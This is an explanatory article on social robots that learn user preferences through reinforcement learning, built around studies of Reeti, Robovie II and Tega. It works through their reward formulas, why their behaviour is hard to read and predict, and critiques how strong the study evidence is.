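# Social robots that learn what their users like, and why their makers cannot fully explain or predict them

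## How social robots learn preferences, and what it means for them to be opaque

Social robots are physical robots that interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture and movement. Researchers have tried them as tutors, exercise coaches, shop guides, bartenders and companions for older people. Some adapt to each person by registering how they react and changing their own behaviour to suit, and end up doing things that no engineer specified in advance. Their makers can't always explain this behaviour or predict what the robot will do next. This is inconvenient in a laboratory, but more serious when someone is harmed. Philosophers dispute whether such harm can fall into a "responsibility gap", where nobody can justly be blamed.

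*How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a harmless example, a robot entertainer that learns what makes a person laugh. It was tested on 24 students at Augsburg University. Each student put on a headset and sat in front of Reeti, a small robot that can make facial expressions. Reeti told different kinds of jokes, grimaced and made silly noises. For each action, software calculated a score from the student's smiles, detected by a webcam, and laughter, picked up by the headset's microphone. Reeti never asked whether anything was funny. Over 25 actions, which took 10 to 15 minutes, it gradually shifted towards whatever that student had been laughing at.

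### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a robot can come to suit its user, which differ partly in who starts the change. In customisation, the user changes the robot directly, for example by picking its voice or setting how often it may send notifications. In adaptation, the robot responds to its surroundings, for example by lowering its voice in a quiet room or turning towards whoever is speaking, and it need not record who that person is. In personalisation, the robot infers things about one individual, stores them, and changes its behaviour accordingly.

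A social robot keeps what it learns about a person's preferences in a user model, which can be a few numbers, a table, a text or the activity of a neural network. *Personalization and Localization in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Gasteiger and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile robot that offers people drinks according to their preferences and the time of day. The robot's record of who likes what is a user model. The paper contrasts this with a social model, which holds the manners of a whole group, such as greeting people with a bow.

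These categories overlap, and Reeti is a borderline case. It learns about one person, but it starts from scratch and has only 15 minutes. Andriella and colleagues reserve personalisation in the strict sense for a model that persists and develops, so they would consider such a short encounter closer to adaptation. Huang, Doğan and Gunes (2026), in *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems*, define personalisation more loosely as the ability to meet an individual user's needs or preferences, which Reeti easily satisfies. They say current robots mostly personalise either by reinforcement learning from immediate reactions, as Reeti does, or by feeding a person's details and history to a large language model.

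Whatever the technique, Andriella and colleagues break the process into input (what the robot observes), modelling (what it infers) and output (what it does differently). For Reeti, the input is smiles and laughs, the model is an estimate of how well each kind of action will be received, and the output is the next joke. The process is a loop, because the output affects the person whose reactions supply the next input. For example, if a robot keeps simplifying tasks for someone it has modelled as slow, that person may respond in ways that appear to confirm the model.

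They place this chain inside a longer life cycle of design, data collection, modelling, interaction, evaluation and retirement. At retirement, somebody has to decide what happens to the stored model. The time that robot and person spend together limits the model's depth, and the range of topics limits its breadth. Broad models are also harder to keep reliable. They trace five risks through these stages: lost autonomy, biased user models, dehumanisation, manipulation and violated privacy. Several of these risks begin at the design stage, because that is when designers choose what the sensors pick up and what the robot tries to maximise.

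### Feedback, reward and policy

Social robots learn preferences from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2020) describes an experiment in which people trained a Sony AIBO robot dog by stroking it when it did well and tapping it when it did badly. Implicit feedback is a reaction that the robot observes and interprets, like the laughs in Augsburg. It takes no effort from the user, but it is noisy, and its accuracy is limited by the software that recognises it. Reeti's laugh detector classified 84% of audio frames correctly on its training database.

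In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from feedback by trying actions and favouring those followed by higher reward. It learns a policy, a rule that maps its situation to its next action. ARIO, a humanlike robot in Akalin and Loutfi's survey, had to get the attention of someone who was reading. It could wave, shake its head, come closer, move around, make a sound or call the person's name. Its policy settled after two hours of interaction and differed from person to person.

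The reward function is the formula or network that scores how things went. A robot bartender in the same survey used this one for each customer:

R = 350·TC − 2·W − TO − SP

TC is 1 when the customer has been served. W is 1 while a customer is ready to order and the robot is not attending to them. TO is 1 while an order is in progress, and SP adds up penalties for rudeness, such as turning away from someone who is still talking. A designer chose the numbers by judgement, deciding that one served customer outweighs 174 of the waiting penalties. Many robots also take later rewards into account by maximising a discounted sum, G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

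No sensor measures what designers care about, so they choose a proxy, a signal they can measure instead. One Pepper robot learned to greet people using a touch sensor on its right hand, receiving a reward of 1 for a handshake and −0.1 for a failed attempt. The sensor detects only contact, so the robot gets the same reward whether a visitor is charmed or just wants to get the greeting over with.

Reeti's reward was also a proxy, calculated as half the average smile score plus half the average laughter score, measured from the punchline to the end of the action. For each kind of action, the robot kept two weights and multiplied them by the current smile and laughter scores to estimate how well that action would do, so it could favour different actions for a bored student and one who was already giggling. It adjusted the weights after every action. A few students laughed early or took a while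 to get the joke, so the joke's reward was too low. In the worst case, the laugh came after the next action had begun. Weber and colleagues thought this was rare and that later steps would probably correct it, although with only 25 actions there were few later steps.

Finally, a robot can explore, trying actions that don't currently look best in order to learn about them. Without some exploration, it can get stuck on an early guess. Reeti first tried every kind of action once, then chose the apparent favourite nine times in ten and at random the rest of the time. But autistic children may find unpredictability distressing, so Andriella and colleagues recommend introducing novelty to them gradually, with a carer or clinician involved.

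### Why designers let robots learn

An engineer could write rules for the robot to follow, which would make its behaviour consistent, but people differ and their needs change. Akalin and Loutfi point out that keeping hand-written rules up to date takes a lot of work, and that people sometimes cannot explain why they behave as they do, which leaves the engineer with little to write down. Rules for the average user, or for the user's age group, are adequate for a first meeting, but they carry the designer's assumptions about what people of that age are like.

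Asking users what they like has drawbacks. Andriella and colleagues note that customisation favours users who have the time, confidence and technical skill to adjust the settings. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes giving feedback during the interaction, through button presses and comparison labels, as mentally demanding and disruptive. According to Akalin and Loutfi, people who train robots also tire of giving feedback, so they give less as training goes on, and they lean towards praise.

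There is a decent case for learning from reactions, but it is less certain that it works. Each of the 24 students in Augsburg sat through two sessions, one with the learning Reeti and one with a version that chose at random. Over both sessions, the learner's advantage in amusement was 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6, so there was no detectable difference. In the first session alone, the 12 students who met the learner were clearly more amused than the 12 who met the random version (p = 0.02, with a large effect of 0.87 standard deviations). Weber and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to first impressions, which they think carried over into the second session regardless of what the robot did then. That may well be right, but they dropped the second session only after seeing the pattern, so the first-session result deserves some caution. They also suspected that the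 random version sometimes seemed funnier because it varied more.

The results for the robot bartender were also mixed. The trained version performed better than the hand-written one and noticed sooner that a customer wanted attention, but it was less stable.

### Three questions about opacity

When people call a learning robot opaque, they can mean several things. Andriella and colleagues observe that when behaviour emerges from hidden patterns in data, even designers may struggle to understand how the robot reached a decision and whether the decision was accurate. Those are separate difficulties, and predicting the robot's next move is another one again. It helps to ask about each on its own:

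- Can the makers read what the robot has learned?
- Can they tell whether it is right?
- Can they predict what the robot will do?

An imaginary robot, about as simple as a learning robot can be, shows how the answers differ. It stands in an office corridor and greets Anna every morning with either a joke or a plain hello. Its user model is two numbers, the smile scores it predicts for each greeting. On Monday night the score is 0.6 for the joke and 0.5 for the hello. Nine times in ten, the robot uses the greeting with the higher score, and otherwise it picks one by a coin toss. After each greeting, it moves that greeting's predicted score halfway towards the score it observed.

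Anyone can read this model. It fits on a sticky note.

The 0.6 measures smiles, so it doesn't show whether Anna enjoys the jokes. She may enjoy them, or she may be smiling out of politeness or at a colleague who walks in with her, and the number would be the same. The robot's own records can't settle which explanation is right, so somebody would have to ask Anna or study her in some other way. The records can even mislead. Andriella and colleagues describe user models that rely mainly on evidence that fits them. By the system's own measures, its predictions are good and its confidence is growing, even though its picture of the person is partial or out of date.

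Prediction goes wrong for a different reason, which is that the robot's later choices depend on how Anna reacts to earlier ones. On Monday night the makers can say that Tuesday's greeting will be a joke with 95% probability (nine times in ten by rule, plus half of the remaining tenth). Suppose it is a joke, but Anna has slept badly and the camera scores her smile at 0.2. The joke's number falls from 0.6 to 0.4, below the plain hello's, and the chance of a joke on Wednesday drops to 5%. The makers know every line of the code, but to predict this drop they would also have needed to know what Anna's face would do. The further ahead they look, the more of her reactions they would have to foresee.

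A robot can also be fairly predictable even when its policy is hard to read. Pepper's handshake policy was a deep neural network that took in camera images and chose between waiting, looking at a person, waving and offering a hand. Nobody can read a preference off its weights the way one can from Anna's two numbers. But if engineers stopped its learning and switched off exploration, they could expect the same action whenever they showed it the same image, and by testing enough images they could get a fair idea of what it would do in similar scenes. Readability also depends on the reader. Akalin and Loutfi warn that showing a robot's internal policy to an untrained person may only confuse them.

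### What a body adds

Much of this applies equally to a film recommendation service, but a robot is physically present, and there is fair evidence that this changes how people respond. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, reviewed 65 experiments that compared a physical robot with an on-screen character or another less embodied version. The results favoured the physical robot outright in 63.1% of the experiments and on balance in another 15.4%. A further 15.4% were neutral, and about 6% went against the robot. These figures show how often a body helped, not by how much, and 24 of the 65 experiments had fewer than 30 participants. In one experiment, artificial agents asked people to do odd things, such as throw books into the trash, and people complied more often when the agent was a physical robot.

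The evidence on trust is mixed. Among the studies that Andriella and colleagues gather, one found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart, although trust in the robot rose over later sessions. Another found no difference in trust between a robot and a smart speaker, but people were more willing to keep using the robot after it had failed. In health care, people trusted a robot more than a tablet and followed its instructions more. What people do for a robot may be partly separate from how much they say they trust it. If so, a questionnaire about trust could miss some of a robot's influence.

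A robot's body also seems to strengthen the effect of personalisation. In one tutoring study, students learned more from a physically present robot that tailored its lessons than from tailored lessons given by a voice or an on-screen character. Andriella and colleagues suggest that personalised behaviour is harder to ignore when a body carries it out, and that people are more likely to see it as intentional or caring. They expect the least scrutiny in roles such as therapist, tutor and carer, where a robot's influence is strongest. Even the corridor robot could mislead Anna in this way. If it gives her a plain hello one morning because of a coin toss, she may wonder what she did to offend it.

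## Robovie II adjusts its distance and gaze to signs of discomfort

Robovie II was a real humanoid robot on wheels, only a little more complicated than the imaginary corridor robot that greets Anna. Some people need more personal space than others, and some are happier to meet another person's gaze. Two people in conversation usually adjust to these differences without noticing. In *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues (2008) wanted Robovie to adjust too, by detecting small body signals, so that nobody had to press a button or answer a question.

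Learning changed only the six numbers in Robovie II's user model. Three were the distances it kept from the person during intimate, personal and social activities. The others were the share of the time that it met the person's gaze, how long it waited between speaking and gesturing, and the speed of its gestures.

### The reward

Robovie scored each interaction with this formula:

R = −0.2·d + 500·g

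Here d is the distance the person moved, in millimetres, and g is the share of the interaction that the person spent looking at the robot, from 0 to 1. The formula is based on the idea that uncomfortable people shift about and look away. If someone moves 300 mm during an interaction and looks at Robovie for 80% of it, the movement subtracts 0.2 × 300 = 60 points, the gaze adds 500 × 0.8 = 400, and the reward is 340.

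With these two weights, each percentage point of time spent looking at the robot adds 5 points to the score, and every 25 mm of movement subtracts 5. Backing away by half a metre lowers the score by 100 points, as does looking elsewhere for a fifth of the time. Facial expression, tone of voice and anything the person says do not affect the score. The maximum is 500, which requires the person to stand completely still and look at the robot the whole time.

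All of this can be inspected, unlike the learned reward networks in some later robots. Two weights make half a metre of retreat count as much as looking away for a fifth of the time, and anyone who disagrees can find those weights and dispute them.

### How the six numbers change

Robovie learned by a policy gradient method. Methods of this kind treat the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, estimate which small changes to them would raise the reward, and move the numbers that way. The version in Robovie came from Kohl and Stone (2004), in *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion*, who had used it to make Sony AIBO robot dogs walk faster. One round goes like this:

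1. The robot starts from its current six numbers.
2. It makes ten variations. In each one, it raises every number by a small fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it alone, at random.
3. It tries out each variation on the person and records the reward.
4. For each number, it sorts the ten trials into three groups (raised, lowered and unchanged) and averages the rewards in each group.
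5. If the unchanged group has the best average, that number stays where it is. Otherwise, the robot subtracts the lowered group's average from the raised group's.
6. It scales the resulting list of six differences to a fixed overall length and uses it to change the six numbers. Then the next round begins.

This example, with invented figures, shows one update to a single parameter, the personal distance. The distance is currently 90 cm, and the robot varies it by 10 cm in either direction.

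| Distance tried | Rewards | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 290, 310, 270 | 290 |
| 90 cm | 330, 350, 320, 340 | 335 |
| 100 cm | 380, 360, 400 | 380 |

The unchanged distance did not do best, so the robot takes the difference, 380 − 290 = 90. Because this is positive, Robovie should stand further away. The size of the move also depends on the other five numbers. Suppose that their differences have a combined length of 120 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The length of the whole list is then √(90² + 120²) = 150, so the personal distance changes by 90/150, or 0.6, of a full step. If a full step is 10 cm, Robovie moves back by 6 cm, to 96 cm. If the trials at 90 cm had averaged 390 instead, it would have stayed there.

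The robot varies all six numbers at once, which saves a lot of time but mixes their effects in the averages. The reward of 400 at 100 cm may be due partly to the distance and partly to slower gestures that happened to come up in the same trial. Such coincidences even out over many trials, but in a round of ten, each average is based on only three or four. If the robot draws its variations independently and with equal chances, one of the three groups for any given number will be empty in about one round in twenty.

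The scaling in the last step also makes the overall change the same size whether the differences between the groups are large or trivial. Unless the unchanged setting scores best for all six numbers, Robovie will make a full-sized change even when the groups differ only by noise.

These weaknesses mattered less for the robot dogs. Their gait was defined by 12 numbers, such as the height of each foot's path, and they timed themselves walking between landmarks. Kohl and Stone's program tried 15 variations per round and tested each one three times because single timings were noisy. After 23 rounds, or just over 1,000 walks in about three hours, the dogs reached 291 mm per second. The team's best hand-tuned gait had reached 245, and the fastest gait anyone had previously learned had reached 270. The engineers wanted speed, which the dogs could measure directly instead of relying on a proxy. Robovie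 had half an hour and relied on the reactions of a person, who might get bored or get used to the robot.

The starting values matter too, since this kind of search finds only the best settings near where it starts. When Kohl and Stone started the dogs from random numbers, the gaits were so violent that the robots kept breaking. When they started from a finely tuned gait, the search had to escape a local peak and ended at 260 mm per second. A rough, slow gait was the best starting point. What a robot learns about a person in this way therefore also depends on where its designers guessed it should start.

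### What happened with 15 people

Fifteen people each spent 30 minutes with Robovie. The researchers aborted the runs of three people and excluded them from the results. These three neither moved nor looked away, although they showed in other ways that they were uncomfortable. With such a person, d stays near 0, g stays near 1, and the reward stays near 500 whatever the robot does. The three averages for each number are then almost equal, so they don't indicate which way to change it. Because the step size is fixed, any remaining noise still causes real changes in behaviour.

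Stopping those runs was sensible, but leaving them out makes the method look better than it was. The proxy failed completely for those three people, a fifth of the participants, and the abstract mentions only the other twelve.

For those twelve, the researchers measured how far Robovie's settings were from each person's own preferences at the start and at the end. The gaps should have shrunk if the learning worked, but a t-test found no significant difference between the initial and final gaps. A test with only 12 people can easily miss a modest improvement, so the result doesn't show that Robovie learned nothing. Mitsunaga and colleagues looked at the individual cases and judged that the adaptation had succeeded at least partly for 11 of the 12.

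With six numbers per person, some will end up near the person's preference by luck, so partial success is weak evidence of learning. Suppose, for illustration, that each number has a one-in-three chance of doing so, independently of the others, and that one hit is enough for partial success. The chance of at least one hit is then 1 − (2/3)⁶, or about 91%, so a robot that learned nothing would partly succeed with about 11 people out of 12. Nobody knows what the real chance was, because the study had no control group with a robot that didn't adapt. Weber and colleagues compared their robot with a Reeti that chose its jokes at random. Without a similar comparison for Robovie, it is also hard to rule out that people simply relaxed over the half hour. If the three excluded people count as failures, the share of partial successes falls from 92% to 73%.

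The abstract nevertheless says the pilot study showed that the mechanism "enables autonomous adaptation to individual preferences". That claim is too strong for a study with a null result and no control. A fairer reading is that the robot may have adapted to some people in some respects.

### Three people Robovie got wrong

One person found Robovie's gestures too fast and stared at them. The formula counts staring as approval. If this person moved only 50 mm and watched the robot throughout, the reward would be −10 + 500 = 490, well above the 340 for the more relaxed person in the earlier example. If faster gestures draw longer stares, trials at higher speed get a higher average reward, and the update makes the gestures faster still. The robot's behaviour would then get steadily further from what the person wanted, even though every part of the program was working correctly. People look at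 things that alarm them as well as things they like, and this ambiguity affects any attempt to infer wishes from behaviour.

Another person's reported preferences differed from what they seemed to be comfortable with. This is a problem for the researchers as well as the robot, because the researchers judged Robovie's success against the preferences they recorded. Robovie learned the wrong thing if the stated preference was right, but it may have done better than its score suggests if the felt preference was right. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because someone first has to decide which preference a considerate robot should follow. People often can't say how far away they like others to stand, but a robot that overrules what they do say because of a few glances is not obviously being considerate.

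The third person also got a poor result, and the researchers could not explain why. This may be the most telling of the three cases, because they had built the learner and knew its six numbers, its two-term reward and its update rule, which fits on half a page.

Robovie's makers could read everything it had learned, but that answered only one of the three questions about opacity. They needed evidence from outside the robot to tell whether what it had learned was right, and in one case even that evidence was ambiguous. As with Anna's greetings, they also could not predict the final values of the six numbers, because these depended on reactions they had not yet seen.

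The robot dogs also surprised their makers, though their learning did not involve human reactions. Kohl and Stone had assumed that an ideal trot would keep two feet on the ground at all times, but the learned gait called for each foot to be on the ground only 43% of the time. They could read that figure after the dogs had learned the gait, but they had not expected it.

### Do newer systems read comfort any better?

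Sensors and software have improved greatly since 2008, but there is less evidence that they have made comfort much easier to detect, at least in people new to the system.

The closest recent counterpart to Robovie's problem is an experiment in *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025). Nineteen people wearing eye-tracking glasses chatted with Ameca, a humanoid robot 187 cm tall with a silicone face, for three minutes at each of four distances, and rated their comfort after each conversation. The average rating fell only slightly, from 8.3 out of 10 at two metres to 7.6 at half a metre. The researchers then trained eight kinds of model to tell from the eye data whether a person was comfortable, and tested each on people whose data had been left out of its training. The best one, a simple decision tree, relied most on the pupil's smallest diameter and was right 67% of the time.

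The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 64% of the recordings had the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have been right almost as often as the model. The model was also worse at recognising discomfort than comfort, and a robot needs to detect discomfort in order to back off. In an earlier experiment, ten people talked to a human experimenter at similar distances, and the most useful eye signal was how lopsided the distribution of their gaze points was. That signal was not the most useful one with Ameca, and the type of model that had done best in the earlier experiment did poorly.

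Software that reads facial expressions can also misread people, as Robovie's formula did when it took a stare for a good sign. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, filmed 35 people aged 70 or over as they talked to a small humanoid robot and to a human. The software often labelled their faces as sad or disgusted when they were probably concentrating. It had labels only for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. A robot that acted on these labels might keep backing away from people who were listening carefully.

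A related task is to tell from people's faces whether a robot has just made a mistake. Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026), in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, invited teams to do this with webcam recordings of 45 people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a human failing at something. The organisers' model performed barely above chance on new people. It labelled most clips as failures, and 87% of all the clips did show a failure, but it rarely recognised the clips where nothing went wrong. In a second task, models had to predict from 29 people's faces whether they expected a scene to end well or badly. The organisers' model scored 0.564 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three teams beat these baselines in at least one part of the challenge. However, all these people were reacting to videos, which is very different from having a robot stand too close.

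Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, found that a system was better at detecting people's reactions to errors when it had already trained on data from the same person. The system uses a neckband whose infrared cameras film the chin and cheeks from below, and software that reconstructs the wearer's expression from the images. It also outperformed the usual webcam methods. Users have to wear the device and spend about five minutes copying facial movements before it works. The researchers had to drop two participants whose large earrings shook and spoiled the images.

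Skin conductance, which rises with sweating and can indicate stress, is also harder to interpret in strangers. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (2026), a survey, includes a comparison that used the same emotion recordings, features and type of model throughout. Accuracy was 21.6 percentage points higher when the people in the test had also supplied training data. This suggests that a robot could learn to read one owner fairly well over months, but would probably do worse with a new visitor it had only half an hour to observe.

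Another approach is to use the social knowledge in a large model. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) hoped to avoid the data collection and reinforcement learning that earlier robots needed. They drove a robot trash barrel around a university café by remote control and recorded how people reacted. They then gave short clips to a vision-language model, which takes in video and answers in text. The model described what the person was doing and chose whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing. An expert checked 108 clips in which someone had apparently glanced at the robot, and judged the descriptions right in 60% of them and the chosen actions right in 73% or 74%, depending on the prompting method.

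These results are useful for a robotic trash barrel, but the model judged whether people wanted service, not whether they were comfortable. The gap between the two percentages also means that in at least 14 clips, the model chose the right action after giving a wrong description. Its plain-English log is easier to read than Robovie's six numbers, but a maker who relied on it to find out why the robot did something would often get a false account. Gaze also remains hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues note that a person whose gaze is fixed on the robot may be welcoming it or may only be curious.

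*Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) predicted comfort from the robot's own movements rather than from the person's body. Thirty-two people walked towards a wheeled robot in a hallway, five times each, and rated every encounter from 1 to 5. Comfort was lower when the robot drove faster, and it dropped sharply when the robot came within about half a metre. Both relationships were statistically significant but moderate. When a predictor that combined six such measurements predicted comfort, the odds that the person was comfortable were 3.67 times as high as when it predicted discomfort.

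This predictor uses speed and distance, which are much easier to measure than a state of mind, and it is not affected by whether a person stares. But Jafari and colleagues ran the robot fast, at 1.4 or 2.8 metres per second, because they expected people's reactions at lower speeds to vary so much that the pattern would disappear. A robot that stands and talks to someone, as Robovie did, works at those lower speeds. The predictor also describes pedestrians in general, so a robot that used it would keep the same distance from someone who likes company as from someone who would rather be left alone.

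## Two tutoring robots: one learns alone, the other under a teacher

Robovie II used a policy gradient method and had half an hour to learn six numbers about each person. Tega, a robot that tells stories to children, had up to eight weekly sessions with each child, but it had 120 numbers to learn. In *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) put Tega in three public schools around Boston, with pupils aged four to six who were bilingual or still learning English. The researchers wanted the robot to learn which stories would hold each child's attention and teach them the most.

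In a typical session, Tega told a story from a library of 81 picture books while a tablet showed the illustrations. The robot, which no adult controlled, stopped now and then to ask a question and afterwards invited the child to retell the story.

### How Tega learned

Tega sorted each moment of a story into one of 20 states, which combined the child's answer to the robot's question with the liveliness of the child's face. The answer was one of five types: no answer, a short answer (up to two words) with or without prompting, or a longer answer with or without prompting. Software scored the face from 0 to 100, and Tega divided the scores into four bands. The bands were set from the child's own range in the first session, because some young children are far more expressive than others.

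In each action, the robot told one sentence. The sentence was one of six types, depending on whether it contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. A word counted as new if it was missing from a list of 1,000 basic English words and the child had never used it in a story.

For each child, Tega kept a table with one value for every pairing of state and action, which makes 20 × 6 = 120 values. Each value estimated how much reward would follow if Tega told that type of sentence in that state. The reward was

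r = 0.5·engagement + 0.5·learning

Engagement depends on n, the band of facial liveliness, numbered from 1 to 4. If the child answered the question, the score is 25·n, which lies between 25 and 100. If not, it is 25·(n − 5), which lies between −100 and −25. The learning score depends on which phrases from the story the child repeated when telling it back:

| What the child repeated | Learning score |
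|---|---|
| No matching phrase | −100 |
| Familiar words and easy grammar | 0 |
| Either a new word, or grammar at or above the child's level | 50 |
| Both | 100 |

The formula included engagement so that the robot wouldn't always choose the hardest story. Facial liveliness, the measure of engagement, is an imperfect proxy, like gaze in Robovie's formula. A child who pulls faces out of boredom may score as high as one who is absorbed in the story.

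Tega filled in its table by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that needs no model of how the child will react. After each retelling, it went back over the sentences it had told and corrected their values:

new value = old value + α·(r + γ·best next value − old value)

The part in brackets is the gap between the latest outcome and the old estimate. The outcome includes the highest value in the table for the next state, so a sentence is also rated higher if it leads to a state with a high value. The discount factor γ sets how much that next value counts, and Park and colleagues don't give a figure for it. The learning rate α is the share of the gap that one update closes. It was 1/(1 + v), where v is the number of visits to that cell of the table, but never less than 0.125.

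This example of one update uses invented figures and assumes γ is 0.9. Tega has made three visits to the cell, so α is 0.25, and the cell's current value is 20. The child answers the question with her face in band 3, which gives 75 for engagement. Later she repeats part of the sentence, in familiar words but with grammar at her own level, which gives 50 for learning. The reward is therefore 62.5. If the best value in the next state is 40, the new value is 20 + 0.25 × (62.5 + 0.9 × 40 − 20), or 39.6. With a γ of 0.5, it would be 35.6.

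Now suppose the same girl is tired. Her face is just as lively, but she doesn't answer and leaves the sentence out of her story. The reward is −75, and if the best next value is again 40, the value falls by three-quarters, to 5.3. It would have almost doubled if she had answered and used the sentence.

Tega had to choose whole books rather than individual sentences, because every book mixes several types of sentence. It chose a book whose sentences had high values or, when exploring, one with types it had seldom tried. The chance of exploring started at 70% and fell to 20% by the fifth session.

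### What the children learned

Park and colleagues compared three groups of children with similar ages and language skills. One group had the learning Tega, one had a Tega that followed a fixed curriculum, and one had no robot. In every second session, both robot groups heard the same four books. The researchers had worked 25 uncommon words into these books, such as "donned" and "clamor". Each book came in three levels of difficulty. The learning Tega picked the level for each child, while the other Tega used levels 1, 2, 2 and 3 in that order.

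The children then took a vocabulary test with four pictures per word, so someone who guessed every time would get 75% wrong.

| Group | Children | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning robot | 22 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fixed curriculum | 22 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| No robot | 23 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Two children in the fixed-curriculum group moved abroad before the end. Children gave about 12 right answers out of 25 with the learning robot, 10 with the fixed curriculum and 6 with no robot, which is what guessing would give. The difference between the two robot groups was 0.69 standard deviations (p = 0.028). That is a respectable effect given that only the choice of books differed, though its true size is uncertain with groups this small.

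The other signs of engagement are harder to interpret. Children with the learning robot had higher skin conductance in every part of the session, including the greeting, when both robots behaved alike. The children may have come to look forward to their stories, or the groups may have differed from the start. Children with the learning robot also leaned forward more often during the stories, which Park and colleagues took as a sign of attention, but they leaned back more often too, so some of this movement could be fidgeting.

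### Did each child get a personal policy?

Park and colleagues conclude that Tega's policy "effectively personalized to each child". As evidence, they report that the tables moved further from their starting point with every session and became different from one another. Across pairs of children, the two tables agreed on the best action in a state 21% of the time on average.

A match rate of 0.21 is low, but with six actions to choose from, the best actions in two tables of random numbers would match only a sixth of the time, or 0.17. The researchers also counted a match when several actions tied for best and the two tables shared at least one of them, which raises the chance rate. So one would expect a rate of about 0.21 whether the 22 children had very different needs or the tables were mostly noise. The tables' growing distance from their starting point doesn't distinguish between these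 explanations, because random updates would also move a table away from where it began.

The policies Tega learned probably contain a lot of noise. Tega told each child about 423 sentences, or only 3.5 for each of the 120 cells. With so few visits, the learning rule roughly averages the scores a cell has received, and an average of three or four scores is unreliable. Suppose one type of sentence is worth 20 points more than another to a particular child, and single scores scatter around their true average with a standard deviation of 60. Tega would then rank the two correctly only about two times in three, and it has six types to rank in each state. None of the policies had converged by the end of the study. Park and colleagues expected this with such sparse data, and suggested sharing information between neighbouring states to speed up learning.

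The vocabulary results show that something about the learning robot's choices helped, but not that its tables had captured what suited each child. The robot may have found a mix of books that suits most children of this age, or the fixed curriculum may have been poor. Whether a sentence counts as new or difficult also depends on the child's own word list and grammar level, so two children with identical tables could still get different books. The benefit could therefore have come from personalisation through the word list and grammar scores rather than through the 120 learned values. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving some children a table that Tega had learned from another child, but they included no such group.

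Another check needs no extra children. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied it to HeartSteps, a phone app that learned when to send people with high blood pressure a suggestion to get moving. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the app's forecasts pointed the same way at least 90% of the time, as if it had learned what worked for them. The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with the same learning algorithm and imaginary users on whom the suggestions had no effect. About 20% of these simulations produced a more extreme count, so the original count of 18 could have been due to chance.

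On closer analysis, the results were more favorable to the app. In the forecasts, suggestions helped 17 of the 18 users, more than in any simulation. When each user was compared with their own simulations, 13 stood out clearly, while the other five results might be due to chance. Even so, HeartSteps had an easier task than Tega. It made as many as 450 decisions per person, about the number of sentences Tega told each child, but it described the benefit of a suggestion with only five numbers and started from estimates based on a pilot study.

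Tega's table is longer than Robovie's six numbers but just as readable. Anyone can look up which type of sentence has the highest value when a particular child is silent and straight-faced. But without a test like the one for HeartSteps, nobody can tell whether that value reflects how the child usually responds or just a couple of unusual sessions.

### Other trials of personalised tutors

To test whether learning about the individual helps, researchers can compare tutors that differ only in that respect. Such comparisons have had mixed results. Baxter, Ashurst and colleagues (2017), in *Robot education peers in a situated primary school study*, found that children learned more of a new subject from a robot that personalised its behaviour than from one that did not.

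Gao, Barendregt and colleagues found no such benefit in *When robot personalisation does not help* (2018). Their Pepper robot helped 24 adults with logic puzzles by offering four kinds of support: information, practical help, sympathy about the difficulty, and comfort. For half of the adults, it learned which kind to use from their progress and whether they said thank you, while for the rest it chose at random. Both groups got faster, and the difference between them was not significant.

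Gao and colleagues also report that the random robot's choices were closer to what people said they liked, and infer that people may prefer variety. Weber and colleagues suspected something similar about their joke-telling Reeti. But the way Gao's study makes the comparison favours the random robot. If someone rates the four kinds of support 5, 4, 4 and 4, the researchers' formula turns this into a preference of 31% for the favourite and 23% for each of the others. On their measure of distance, which runs from 0 to 1, a robot that correctly found the favourite and always used it would be 0.67 away from this person's preferences, while a robot that chose at random would be 0.05 away.

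Recent robot trials have been too small to show whether personalisation helps people learn. *Teachy Mini* (2026) tested a tutor built on a large language model with 24 people. The tutor personalised its teaching more consistently than a control robot, but learning, motivation and acceptance did not differ significantly. Maaz, Mounsef and Maalouf (2025), in *CARE*, report that pupils with a personalised maths robot improved by about 8% more than pupils with a human teacher. Each group had five pupils, and those with the robot worked one at a time in the library while the others sat in class. The study did not include a robot without personalisation for comparison.

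The maths robot placed pupils in one of three levels according to their scores, speed, facial expression and opinion of the lesson. Maaz and colleagues report 100% accuracy, but they tested it on imaginary pupils. They generated combinations of scores and expressions in a spreadsheet, and two teachers removed those that looked unrealistic. The model needed only 2% of the remaining 2,936 entries, about 59 of them, to classify all the others correctly. This shows that the entries follow a simple pattern, but it is little evidence of whether the robot would place a real child correctly.

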